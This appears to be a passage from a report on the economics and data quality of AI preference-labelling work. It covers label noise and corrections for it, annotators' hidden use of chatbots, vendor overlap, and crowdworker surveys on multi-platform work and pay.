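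*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched the same dataset for labels that conflicted with those on similar prompts. The researchers showed an AI model one labelled comparison as an example and measured whether this raised or lowered the probability the model gave to the label on a similar comparison. A second AI model then judged the most extreme cases. Retraining after correcting or removing the flagged labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent overall. The gain was 3.1 to 3.5 per cent on test comparisons whose own labels had been wrong and were then corrected.

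Errors in test data can make a good model look bad. Where the AI judge judged a label in the HH-RLHF test set to be wrong, language models trained on preferences disagreed with that label 73 to 83 per cent of the time. A developer that trusted the test set would have counted those disagreements as failures by the model. But no person confirmed that the labels were wrong, and AI models may share preferences that the original annotators did not have.

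Song and colleagues also searched HelpSteer2 for pairs in which a chatbot response with the highest possible helpfulness rating resembled one with a very low rating. The AI judge confirmed 18 contradictions among 70 pairs that their method flagged, compared with 4 among 70 randomly chosen pairs. The faults it found in top-rated responses included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Missing a false citation is plainly an error, unlike preferring long answers, though the cause could be carelessness or a lack of time or knowledge.

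### When noise averages out

Random errors pull the result towards an even split, as the coin-tossers did in an earlier example. If annotators reverse a share ε of labels regardless of content, and a share p of careful people prefer the first response, the share of labels favouring it is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When p is 60 per cent and ε is 20 per cent, this gives 56 per cent. The majority still favours the right response, but the lab needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect that majority with the same confidence. An annotator who tosses a coin on 40 per cent of pairs has the same effect, because half of those tosses give the wrong label.

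If a lab knows ε, it can correct for these errors during training. *Robust DPO*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, replaces the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with

[(1 − ε) × penalty under the recorded label − ε × penalty under the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty the correct labels would have given. The correction removes the bias but cannot restore lost information. When ε is 50 per cent, the denominator is zero and nothing can be learned. According to the guide, rates of 5 to 20 per cent cover most real annotation noise, while Liu and colleagues cite work that found rates above 20 per cent in many datasets. Both ranges depend on what the researchers count as noise.

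Collecting more labels does not help if the errors mostly favour the same kind of response. Suppose 60 per cent of careful people prefer the shorter of two responses, but 30 per cent of annotators always choose the longer one and the rest choose carefully. Only 42 per cent of labels then favour the shorter response, and collecting a million labels would make the lab more confident in the wrong answer. If the same 30 per cent had chosen at random, 57 per cent of labels would have favoured the shorter response.

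*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes tests in which the chance of a reversed label depended on features of the responses, such as length. As the share of reversed labels rose, the accuracy of all existing training methods fell sharply. Ordinary direct preference optimisation was among the most sensitive, while methods designed for noisy labels did somewhat better. A method that also learned which pairs were likely to have reversed labels did best.

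In PluriHarms, people with above-average inconsistency also rated content about 13 points less harmful on the 100-point scale. Including their answers therefore lowers the average harm rating.

Treating real disagreement as noise can cause a different kind of bias. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority choices predicted a clear winner even on divisive pairs. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model gave the response it scored higher a 66 per cent chance of winning on average. Training on every annotator's answer reduced this to 58 per cent, but the model still could not reliably tell divisive pairs from others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

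### Annotators who use AI

Answers copied from a chatbot can also bias a dataset, because everyone who copies the same model submits that model's preferences. The lab then pays human rates for judgments that an AI model would have supplied for less than a cent each.

The most detailed recent measurements come from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged as suspicious anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI.

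By these criteria, 8 per cent of participants from Prolific and 83.7 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk had used AI for the same five-minute survey. Both groups had approval ratings above 98 per cent. Each figure is based on about 50 people, so the true Prolific rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 per cent, but the gap between the platforms is much too large to be due to chance. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or operating several accounts.

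Earlier estimates that Xu and Malkin review fall between the two. One study estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI on a summarising task, and 34 per cent of participants in another online survey said they had used it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-written answers. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them.

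None of these studies measured AI use in preference comparisons, but there is some evidence that data labellers use AI in their work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators, describes private WhatsApp groups where workers learned to use AI models for their tasks and to keep several accounts in case a platform suspended one.

The survey methods would catch fewer of these annotators, because an annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot, read its answer and click a button without pasting anything back. A vendor could record the copying, but not if the annotator takes a screenshot. Timing is not a reliable sign either. Suspected AI users in the survey took longer than others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though this difference could be due to chance. Comparing many annotators' choices with an AI model's,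 as in the peer-prediction method described earlier, looks more promising for simple choices.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use it, they detected no cases among 50 people, compared with four without the request. This difference could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of people apparently still used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave one-word or irrelevant answers.

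Only 67 per cent of suspected AI users answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of other respondents, although current chatbots could all answer it. They may have used AI for the written answers and clicked at random elsewhere. A project that asks for both a choice and a written reason could therefore get a good reason attached to a random choice.

### The same work on different platforms

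If quality differs greatly between vendors, a lab gains more by choosing the right one than by adding a second. Several studies have compared crowd platforms, mostly on surveys. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, with about 4,000 participants in two studies, found considerable differences between platforms in attention, comprehension and honesty. Without screening, only Prolific did well on every measure. When the researchers admitted only people with good approval ratings, CloudResearch (a service that recruits people for online studies) also did well, but Mechanical Turk still did badly.

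Crowdwork platforms have funded some comparisons of this kind. OConnel et al. (2025) point out that Prolific funded two studies that favoured it, and that CloudResearch sponsored a paper that disagreed with those studies.

Approval ratings did not predict quality in the comparison with about 4,000 participants. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* suggests that this is because academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so a careless participant can keep a low rejection rate. Shared ratings can therefore discipline annotators only if buyers record bad work.

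Two studies used tasks closer to preference labelling. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), separate groups of people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific compared the quality of video clips. Each clip's average scores on the two platforms were closely correlated (0.94), but the researchers had screened both groups, and averaging many scores hides individual carelessness. People on Prolific also gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze than people on Mechanical Turk did.

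In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), people judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.101 on Mechanical Turk and 0.144 on Prolific, both barely above chance. People did not share a standard for judging bias, and changing platforms made little difference to how much they agreed.

### When two vendors use the same people

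When a lab sends the same comparisons to two vendors, the two sets of labels are less independent if many people work for both. Survey companies have faced this problem for years. They recruit members into panels, and *Online panels in social science research* notes that they sometimes buy access to competitors' panels.

An Advertising Research Foundation study reported in Research Live's *Multiple panel membership ‘doesn't affect quality’* found that 2 to 19 per cent of respondents were duplicates when it combined two panels, with an average well below 10 per cent. Morning Consult's *Collecting Unique, High-Quality Respondents in Today's Online Sample Marketplace* presents data from a polling company in which one panel consistently supplied 65 per cent of its responses from its own source, and another less than 5 per cent. A lab that chose two vendors like the second panel could be buying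 from much the same pool.

Two vendors can share many annotators and still rarely have the same person judge the same pair twice. Suppose vendors A and B each have 1,000 annotators, 200 of whom work for both. If each vendor labels the same pairs once, assigning them to annotators at random, both labels will come from the same person for one pair in 5,000 on average. With 20 specialists at each vendor and 10 in common, the rate is one in 40. It could be much higher if annotators choose their own tasks and look for ones they have done before.

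Shared annotators also bring the same habits to both vendors, which is a bigger problem. Suppose they produce half of each vendor's labels and always choose the longer response, while 60 per cent of the other annotators prefer the shorter one. At both vendors, 70 per cent of labels will favour the longer response. The lab will see close agreement between the vendors, even though nobody labelled the same pair twice, and may take it as confirmation that the labels are right.

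No study links the number of vendors an annotator works for to the accuracy of their preference labels. The nearest evidence is on people who belong to several survey panels, and it does not show that they are generally careless. *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* used four surveys with about 2,400 people each and classified respondents as professional, average or novice by how many surveys they had completed and how many panels they belonged to. Novices were the most likely to give low-quality answers, although professionals were the most likely to say they had joined for money.

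*Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) used web-browsing records rather than self-reports to identify professional survey-takers, defined as people who made more than 100 visits a day to survey sites. Professionals made up 34.7 per cent of people recruited through Lucid, a company that combines respondents from many sources, compared with 7.6 per cent from the polling company YouGov and 1.7 per cent from Facebook advertisements. Professionals finished surveys 7 to 19 per cent faster. The study found only weak evidence that they gave the same answer to every question in a list, and their answers were no less stable in a later survey.

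The same records showed that 71.5 per cent of the Lucid group and 15.3 per cent of the YouGov group tried to reopen a questionnaire at least an hour after first visiting it. Professionals did this far more often than others. The survey sites may have turned these people away, and some may have wanted to finish an incomplete answer. The Advertising Research Foundation also concluded that multiple membership harmed quality only when people took the same survey more than once.

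NORC's *Professional Respondents In Nonprobability Panels* is more critical. People who volunteered for panels were more likely to belong to several than members of NORC's own randomly selected panel. NORC recommends random selection because it gives better data on several measures. But volunteers differ from randomly selected people in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of joining several panels.

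The results for professionals and novices have the same limitation, because people who answer carelessly may give up or lose their accounts before they become professionals. This would make experience appear to improve quality even if joining a second panel made everyone's answers slightly worse. Survey panels also differ from annotation projects, which can last for weeks and may dismiss people for poor work. The browsing records date from 2018 and 2019, before respondents could have a chatbot answer for them.

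A lab could look for shared annotators even if its vendors refuse to identify them. It could send both vendors the same 40 close comparisons, on which careful people split 60 to 40, and ask for a code number for each annotator. Two different people would match on about 21 of the 40 on average. One person with two accounts would match on about 38, if careful people repeat their answers 95 per cent of the time, as in the earlier monitoring example. If the lab compared enough accounts, a few strangers would match that closely by chance, so it would need to test suspicious accounts on more pairs. Two strangers who copied the same chatbot would also match on nearly every pair, and their labels would not be independent either.

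## Surveys and interviews: how many platforms annotators use and what they earn

A vendor knows how much an annotator works for it, but not whether the same person also works for its rivals. Researchers therefore have to ask annotators whether they multi-home, and the answer depends on the period they ask about. Suppose Ana labels for vendor A in the first half of a month and for vendor B in the second half, and has an unused account at vendor C. She has three accounts and worked for two vendors that month, but she worked for only one at any given time.

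The models' predictions depend on different counts of an annotator's platforms. If Ana can return to B immediately, her account there weakens A's threat of dismissal even in months when she doesn't use it. A bonus at B draws her attention away from A only if she is working for both at about the same time. The main surveys covered platform use in the past month or at any time in the past, or other jobs of any kind, but none measured work for several vendors in the same week.

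### How many people use more than one platform

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, surveyed 3,500 workers on five platforms in 2015 and 2017: Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. In *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (2018), Berg, Furrer and colleagues found that almost half had worked on more than one platform in the previous month, and 21 per cent on three or more. They attribute the large share who used only one to the difficulty of starting on another, where newcomers have to do unpaid tasks and build a reputation before earning much.

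People multi-homed most on the platforms where they worked the fewest hours. On Prolific, Clickworker and Microworkers, where respondents averaged between 4.5 and 17 hours a week, 53 to 66 per cent had used several platforms, compared with 29 to 38 per cent on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, where they averaged 27 to 37 hours. A shortage of work may push people to a second platform, or using several platforms may leave them less time for each.

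Some people took the survey more than once. In 2017, the researchers excluded 159 of 3,345 entries as repeats, most of which had come through different platforms. They identified the repeats by comparing demographic details, written answers, browsers and email addresses. A lab that posts the same comparisons on several platforms may also get repeat answers, but it would have much less information to identify them with if each answer is just a click on one of two responses.

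*Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 577 Prolific users in nine European countries, conducted in March and April 2024. Of these, 59 per cent had never used another platform for small online tasks. The other 41 per cent had used a mean of 3.42 platforms and a median of two, including Prolific. These figures include platforms that people had tried and abandoned, so the share who were multi-homing at the time was probably below 41 per cent.

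The 41 per cent also depends on what counts as a platform. The researchers counted paid survey websites separately, and 60 per cent of respondents had used them. But most respondents' last task on Prolific was also a questionnaire or survey. Work for AI companies was much more common on the other platforms. One person there had to choose the better of two AI-generated audio clips. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who answer questionnaires than about people who compare chatbot responses.

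The two surveys are not evidence that multi-homing has declined, because about 86 per cent of the Prolific users in the ILO's 2017 survey lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and neither country was in the 2024 survey.

Both surveys may overstate how common multi-homing is, because they recruited people through platforms. Suppose 50 people use only platform A, 50 use only platform B, and 100 use both. Half of the 200 workers multi-home, but so do 100 of the 150 users on each platform, or two-thirds. A survey run on either platform will tend to produce the higher figure. The difference is smaller if people with two accounts log in to each less often and so miss more surveys. The higher figure is the relevant one for a lab that buys from one vendor, since it describes the people who will label the lab's data.

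The evidence from Latin America is much thinner. For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators she found through online platforms and WhatsApp and Signal groups. They reported using Remotasks, Outlier, Appen, Telus International, TransPerfect and Populii, among other platforms. The share with two or more jobs was 71.4 per cent, but a job could be anything from cleaning to a second annotation platform. Since 71.4 per cent of 30 isn't a whole number, some respondents presumably skipped the question. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, itself a vendor.

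*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. In response to a similar question, 37 per cent reported one additional job and 18 per cent reported two or more. Again, the other jobs were not necessarily in annotation.

Even a direct question about vendors would be hard to answer in this part of the market. GlobalLogic employs some of its workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive and Cynet. Someone who moved from Digitive to Cynet would have a new employer but could still be rating Google's products for GlobalLogic. An annotator with accounts on Remotasks and Outlier is on two platforms but has only one vendor, because Scale AI owns both.

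In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now*, Fowler (2026) describes multi-homing across five platforms, with 20 contracts in eight months. That total does not show how many contracts overlapped.

### Annotators on Outlier

The largest recent survey of American annotators covers only annotators on one platform, Outlier. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, ran it in October 2025 for *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI funded. The firm emailed a random selection of Outlier's annotators in the United States and kept 914 responses after removing careless and incomplete ones. It did not publish a response rate.

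This was part-time work for most of them. About 30 per cent spent less than ten hours a week on it, and only 9 per cent spent 40 hours or more. These hours included onboarding and research, so they are not the same as paid hours. People with full-time jobs did less, and nearly three-quarters of them worked under 20 hours.

| Main activity outside Outlier | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| Full-time job | 23% |
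| Only other freelance work, and looking for a job | 16% |
| Self-employed or business owner | 15% |
| Part-time job | 12% |
| Full-time parent or caregiver | 10% |
| Only other freelance work, and not looking for a job | 9% |
| Student | 7% |
| None of these | 6% |
| Retired | 3% |

Oxford Economics says 94 per cent of annotators are engaged in other professional or educational activities, but that total includes caregivers and retired people. The quarter whose only other activity was freelance work may include many who label for other vendors. But a teacher who labels for three vendors in the evenings would be counted under "full-time job", so the freelance share is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of annotators who multi-home.

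When asked what they would do if there were no annotation work, 93 per cent said they would look for other income. Some 39 per cent would cut their spending, 16 per cent would use up savings and 13 per cent would borrow. The 93 per cent figure measures how many would look for other income, not how long they would take to find it, so it doesn't show that annotators can move easily. In the models of effort, that time determines how much a careless annotator stands to lose. The other income also need not come from another vendor.

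Oxford Economics also estimated that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. It combined Scale AI's records with an estimate of the size of the market, then adjusted for people who work on several platforms and would otherwise be counted more than once. If the average annotator worked on 1.5 platforms, for example, 200,000 people would have 300,000 active accounts. The adjustment factor would have been useful evidence on multi-homing, but Oxford Economics did not publish it or explain where it came from.

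Vendors' own totals have the same problem. According to 凤凰网, Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor's figure counts people who worked in a given week, but Scale AI's could include many who registered and did little or no work. Adding totals across vendors would also count multi-homers more than once.

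### Pay, waiting and time limits

The Scale AI survey includes no figures for pay, although 94 per cent of respondents said income had drawn them to the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported median pay of $15 an hour among the 137 people whose answers they used. Median paid hours were 29 a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks.

About four-fifths of these workers were employees, mostly of firms such as Telus, GlobalLogic and WeLocalize, rather than freelancers on an open platform. Part-time employees earned a median wage of $14.60, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. The contractors' figure comes from only 21 people. It also overstates their advantage over part-time employees, because contractors were much more likely to go unpaid during training (56 per cent did), and contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

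The $15 an hour covers only paid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits three unpaid hours earns $13.59 for each hour at the computer, or $11.76 if they wait eight. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own pay with waiting included, 73 per cent believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

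Time limits can reduce pay further. Some 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for only five, which would cut a wage of $14 an hour to $7. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task expired when its time ran out and the worker was paid nothing for it. One such project gave people two hours to make an AI model fail, and those who did not succeed were not paid for that time.

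Under these rules, an hourly wage rewards skimming, much as payment by the task does. Some workers hide the extra time instead. Chris, a television writer in 凤凰网's article, switched off his monitoring software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid once he had passed the limit. His recorded hours would overstate both his speed and his hourly pay.

In the ILO's 2017 survey, workers across the five platforms earned a median of $3.00 per hour of paid work, but $2.16 when they also counted time spent looking for tasks, taking tests and doing work that buyers rejected. They spent about 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour.

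People may not remember their unpaid time accurately. On Prolific, ILO respondents reported 14 unpaid minutes per paid hour, but in a survey by the German trade union IG Metall, most people on Prolific said they spent slightly more than 60 minutes searching for each hour of actual work. At the ILO's average of $5.45 per paid hour, the first figure implies overall pay of about $4.40 an hour and the second less than $2.75.

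Tracking software doesn't rely on workers' memory. Berg and colleagues cite research that used a browser plug-in to follow about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers and found median pay of around $2 an hour, including unpaid time. In the ILO survey, the median American on Mechanical Turk reported $5.63 an hour and the median Indian $1.67. Sampling may explain part of the gap between the tracked and reported figures, since the ILO only accepted Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate of 95 per cent.

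In Europe, Miceli and colleagues found that respondents reported median earnings of €20 to €25 a month. Three-quarters earned less than €50, though a few made as much as €2,000. More than half had done ten tasks or fewer in the previous month, so these figures mostly reflect how little people worked and are a poor guide to their hourly rates.

### Why people add vendors

The best-documented reason for using several platforms is that projects stop. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya's experience at Mercor (also published in Chinese by 凤凰网). She was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when her first project ended without warning. A later project was almost identical but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Chris had months without work between projects that demanded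 long hours. Mimi, a screenwriter, was told for five weeks that a paused project was about to restart.

Nearly all the workers Dzieza asked said that Mercor's projects tended to demand more, allow less time and pay less as they went on. This gives annotators a reason to look elsewhere even while a project is running. But annotators who lose a project may also find another through the same vendor. Mercor offered Katya new work within days of cancelling her earlier project.

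Some people take up this work because of money trouble elsewhere. In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now*, an essay WIRED co-published, Fowler describes turning to AI training after a producer defaulted on a six-figure payment. A comment in a screenwriters' Facebook group recommended Mercor as easy money. Someone in that position needs a steady income, which a single short contract cannot provide.

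Workers can also run out of tasks while a project is still open. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before they ran out. Mushro describes a woman in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at 4 a.m. and sometimes finds all the tasks gone if she is 15 minutes late. The ILO researchers noted that Prolific limited how many tasks each person could see. One worker wanted to make Prolific their main site but could not find enough to do there.

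A second account helps with this kind of shortage only if its work can wait. In Dzieza's feature, workers expecting a batch of tasks one evening asked whether they could go to sleep and got no answer. Anyone who had promised those hours to another vendor would have had to miss work for one of them. Unpredictable work gives annotators a reason to multi-home but also makes it harder.

Vendors also close accounts. About 31 per cent of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months, apparently because of an automated flag, and regained it only when a manager intervened. Annotators who expect such mistakes can protect their income by working for a second vendor. Careless annotators get the same protection, which is why the models predict that having a second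 vendor weakens the threat of dismissal.

Annotators weigh these benefits against the difficulty of getting started. More than half of respondents in the same survey received no pay for qualification tests, and one person who had worked on several platforms said that people can pass a test and still get no work. Miceli and colleagues add that workers usually cannot take test results or ratings from one platform to another. Workers also have to learn new rules, since each platform has its own measures of productivity, as Dzieza observes in a passage reprinted by Longreads.

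### Why the surveys cannot show what multi-homing does to pay

| Survey | People | Nearest measure of multi-homing | Pay | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 2017 survey | 2,350 users of five platforms | More than one platform in the past month: almost half, including the 2015 survey | Median $2.16 an hour, including unpaid time | ILO |
| Miceli and colleagues | 577 Prolific users in Europe | More than one platform at any time: 41% | Median €20 to €25 a month | Funded by the Left group in the European Parliament |
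| Mushro | 30 annotators in Latin America | Two or more jobs: 71.4% | No figure | Author affiliated with a vendor |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers in the United States | At least one other job: 55% | Median $15 per paid hour | A union and an advocacy group |
| Scale AI | 914 Outlier annotators in the United States | None published | No figure | Funded by a vendor |

The sponsors' interests are clearest in the two American surveys. The union was campaigning for better pay and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which people with complaints may be more likely to join. Scale AI had an interest in presenting the work as flexible and worthwhile. Its survey went to annotators on Outlier's list, so it may have missed many who had left or lost their accounts. Neither sample reliably represents all American annotators, but the two sets of results are compatible,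 because someone can value choosing their hours and still spend several of them waiting without pay.

To connect pay with multi-homing, researchers need data on both from the same workers. The ILO collected both, but the pay regressions that Berg and colleagues published cover only Mechanical Turk and leave out the number of platforms each worker used. Comparing platforms does not help much, because Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower both had relatively little multi-homing, yet Americans on Mechanical Turk had the highest average pay in the survey and CrowdFlower workers had the lowest.

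In the European survey, the 17 per cent who relied on platforms as their main source of income had used 2.46 platforms on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Among the top quarter of earners, those who relied on platforms earned €1,228 over three months, compared with €520 for the others. People who depend on this income have more reason both to work long hours and to try more platforms, so these figures do not show that using more platforms raised their pay.

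Selection can also make multi-homing look worse than it is, as it may have done among the drivers in Suzhou. A worker who joined a second vendor because the first had too few tasks may still earn less than someone with a full week of work at one vendor, even if the second account doubled her income.

Joining a second platform can lower a person's average pay per hour worked but raise it when unpaid waiting time is counted. Suppose Ana works ten hours a week for vendor A at $20 an hour and waits another five hours without pay, so she earns $200 in 15 hours. She then joins vendor B and fills the five idle hours with work at $15 an hour.

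| | Vendor A only | Vendors A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | $200 | $275 |
| Pay per paid hour | $20 | $18.33 |
| Pay per hour including waiting | $13.33 | $18.33 |

Ana is $75 a week better off. Her pay has fallen by 8 per cent on the measure behind the $15 median and risen by more than a third on the ILO's broader measure, and both figures are correct.

A survey that followed Ana before and after she joined B, and recorded all of her hours, could show how the second account affected her pay. It could not show how multi-homing affects pay in general, because when many people do it, both the work available to each person and the rates may change, as in the ride-hailing models. Those changes would also affect annotators with only one account, so comparing them with multi-homers would miss part of the effect.

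## Market records: advertised pay and labs that changed vendors

Labs are even harder to survey than annotators. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to name the annotation services behind their AI models. Silva pieced together the network of services from news reports, union statements and company publications. Job listings and the accounts of Appen, a publicly listed vendor, give some idea of what vendors offer annotators and what they charge labs.

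### How many vendors each lab uses

Of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, 18 had links to Amazon, 15 to Google and 15 to Microsoft. These counts add up to 48, so at least nine vendors served two or more of the three companies. Labs therefore often share vendors with their competitors.

Silva notes that the list is probably incomplete because it relies on public information. Some links are also uncertain. For example, Scale AI did not confirm that it works for Amazon. The counts cover all kinds of data work, including labelling for self-driving cars. They also don't show how much work each vendor received, so Amazon could be buying nearly all its preference labels from one of its 18 vendors.

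Different teams within a company may also choose their own vendors, so a company with 15 vendors could in principle have 15 teams that each single-home. Appen (2026) reported in an April update that it had won deals with new divisions of existing customers and its first deals with two new developers of large AI models. A team that single-homes can still leave its vendor fairly easily if colleagues already have a contract with a different vendor.

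Microsoft hosts a crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects directly to the vendors Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. An annotator could join all three and still be working for the same buyer, Microsoft, through each of them.

### Large gaps in advertised pay

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares the hourly rates on vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Across ten kinds of work, the best-paying vendor's median rate for roles open to US residents was typically 4.35 times the worst-paying vendor's. The table shows some of the gaps. Its last four rows may include roles open only to people outside the US.

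| Work | Highest median | Lowest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance combined, open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) | 12.5 |
| Testing models for unsafe behaviour, open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) | 3.0 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
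| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Comparing the highest rate with the lowest exaggerates what an annotator would gain by changing vendors. Suppose ten vendors offer a kind of work, the logarithms of their rates follow a bell curve, and the highest rate is typically 4.35 times the lowest. Then the rates of half of all pairs of vendors differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

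Differences in skill probably explain much of the gaps. A category that combines law, medicine and finance can include both surgeons and bookkeepers. Surge AI's $300 is higher than any vendor's median for medicine, law or finance alone. A vendor's median for a combined group can't exceed the highest median among its parts, so the $300 must come from roles outside those three fields or from too few roles to list separately. But even within law, one vendor advertises seven times the pay of another.

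The pricing model limits how far pay can differ for the same people, because changing vendors costs an annotator at most t₁. If vendor A pays 20 and t₁ is 8, vendor B loses all its annotators when it pays less than 12. If A paid 4.35 times as much as B, B would pay only 4.6 and could keep annotators only if t₁ were more than 15.4, nearly twice the value in the example. A gap that large between vendors recruiting the same people would therefore be a sign of considerable market power, as long as A had room for everyone who wanted to join.

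Vendor A may not have room for more annotators. In the model, annotators can join any vendor they like, but a vendor that advertises $150 an hour can turn away nearly all its applicants. Vendor B can then pay much less, even if its annotators are free to leave, because A won't take them.

Search costs are hard to separate from limited access. Suppose Ana earns $25 an hour and could earn $50 at another vendor, where applying takes six unpaid hours. If the vendor is sure to accept her, she makes up for the unpaid time after six hours of work at the higher rate. If only one in 20 such applications succeeds, she should expect to spend 120 hours applying, worth $3,000 at her current rate. A 30-hour project would earn her only $750 more than her current work, so she is better off staying.

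The rate card compares listings rather than people, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. A better test would take annotators accepted by two vendors and compare what each vendor pays them for the same task. If the gap remained for people who could choose either vendor at any time, skill and access could not explain it.

Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings. 凤凰网 reports that Katya first came across Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but her first project stopped. Mercor warns in its generalist listing that projects can end early. Someone who works 15 hours a week at $50 an hour earns $1,500 if the project ends after two weeks, less than the $3,600 they would earn at $30 an hour over eight weeks.

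Each listing counts once in a vendor's median, however many people the vendor plans to hire for it. Roles without an hourly rate are missing, and they may include a lot of work paid by the task. AITraining.jobs is a job board, so it benefits if annotators believe comparing vendors is worthwhile.

### How much of the lab's money reaches annotators

Annotators on Prolific receive $70 of every $100 that a buyer spends, and workers on Mechanical Turk received $83 at the basic fee. Few managed vendors publish comparable figures, but Appen has to publish accounts because its shares trade on the Australian stock exchange. The table uses figures from Appen's interim report for the six months to June (Appen, 2026), which cover all of its data work and not just preference labels.

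| Cost per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd services | $50.2 | $45.3 |
| Employees working on projects | $12.8 | $18.1 |
| Other employees | $25.0 | $21.6 |
| Everything else | $32.0 | $19.5 |
| Total | $120.0 | $104.5 |

"Crowd services" presumably means mostly payments to Appen's freelance contributors. These contributors received less than half of what customers paid, or at most 63 per cent if we include employees who work on projects. The contributors' share fell by five points in a year, but Appen may not have cut their rates. The share for project employees rose by about the same amount, and Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) attribute the small fall in gross margin, from 37.0 to 36.7 per cent, to a different mix of customers and projects.

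Appen still lost money in both periods, so a wide gap between what labs pay and what annotators receive does not prove that the vendor makes a large profit from its power over annotators. Some of the gap pays for software, recruitment and checking, which a buyer on Prolific mostly handles itself. Appen also gets 67.9 per cent of its revenue from five customers. If those customers can push down its prices, annotators may earn much less than their work is worth to labs, with most of the benefit going to the labs.

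Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If it pays that much seven days a week, the average contractor receives about $930 a week, equivalent to 16 to 19 hours at the generalist rate of $50 to $60 an hour. That average could include a few specialists earning several hundred dollars an hour and many people with hardly any work. Mercor's margin can't be calculated because its revenue for the same period isn't public.

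### Why freelancers may keep more than workers on Mechanical Turk

The elasticity of about 0.1 on Mechanical Turk implied that workers received less than a fifth of the value of their work. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) found a much more favourable result for an online platform where people hire freelancers for jobs such as programming, writing and administration. They used records of about 170,000 hourly jobs posted between January 2008 and June 2010.

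Workers were plentiful there too. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs, and buyers hired only 1,100 of them. Yet the workers they hired kept about 46 per cent of the surplus, which is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the least a worker would accept, not counting the platform's fee. Workers gained $1.97 per hour worked, and buyers gained $2.27.

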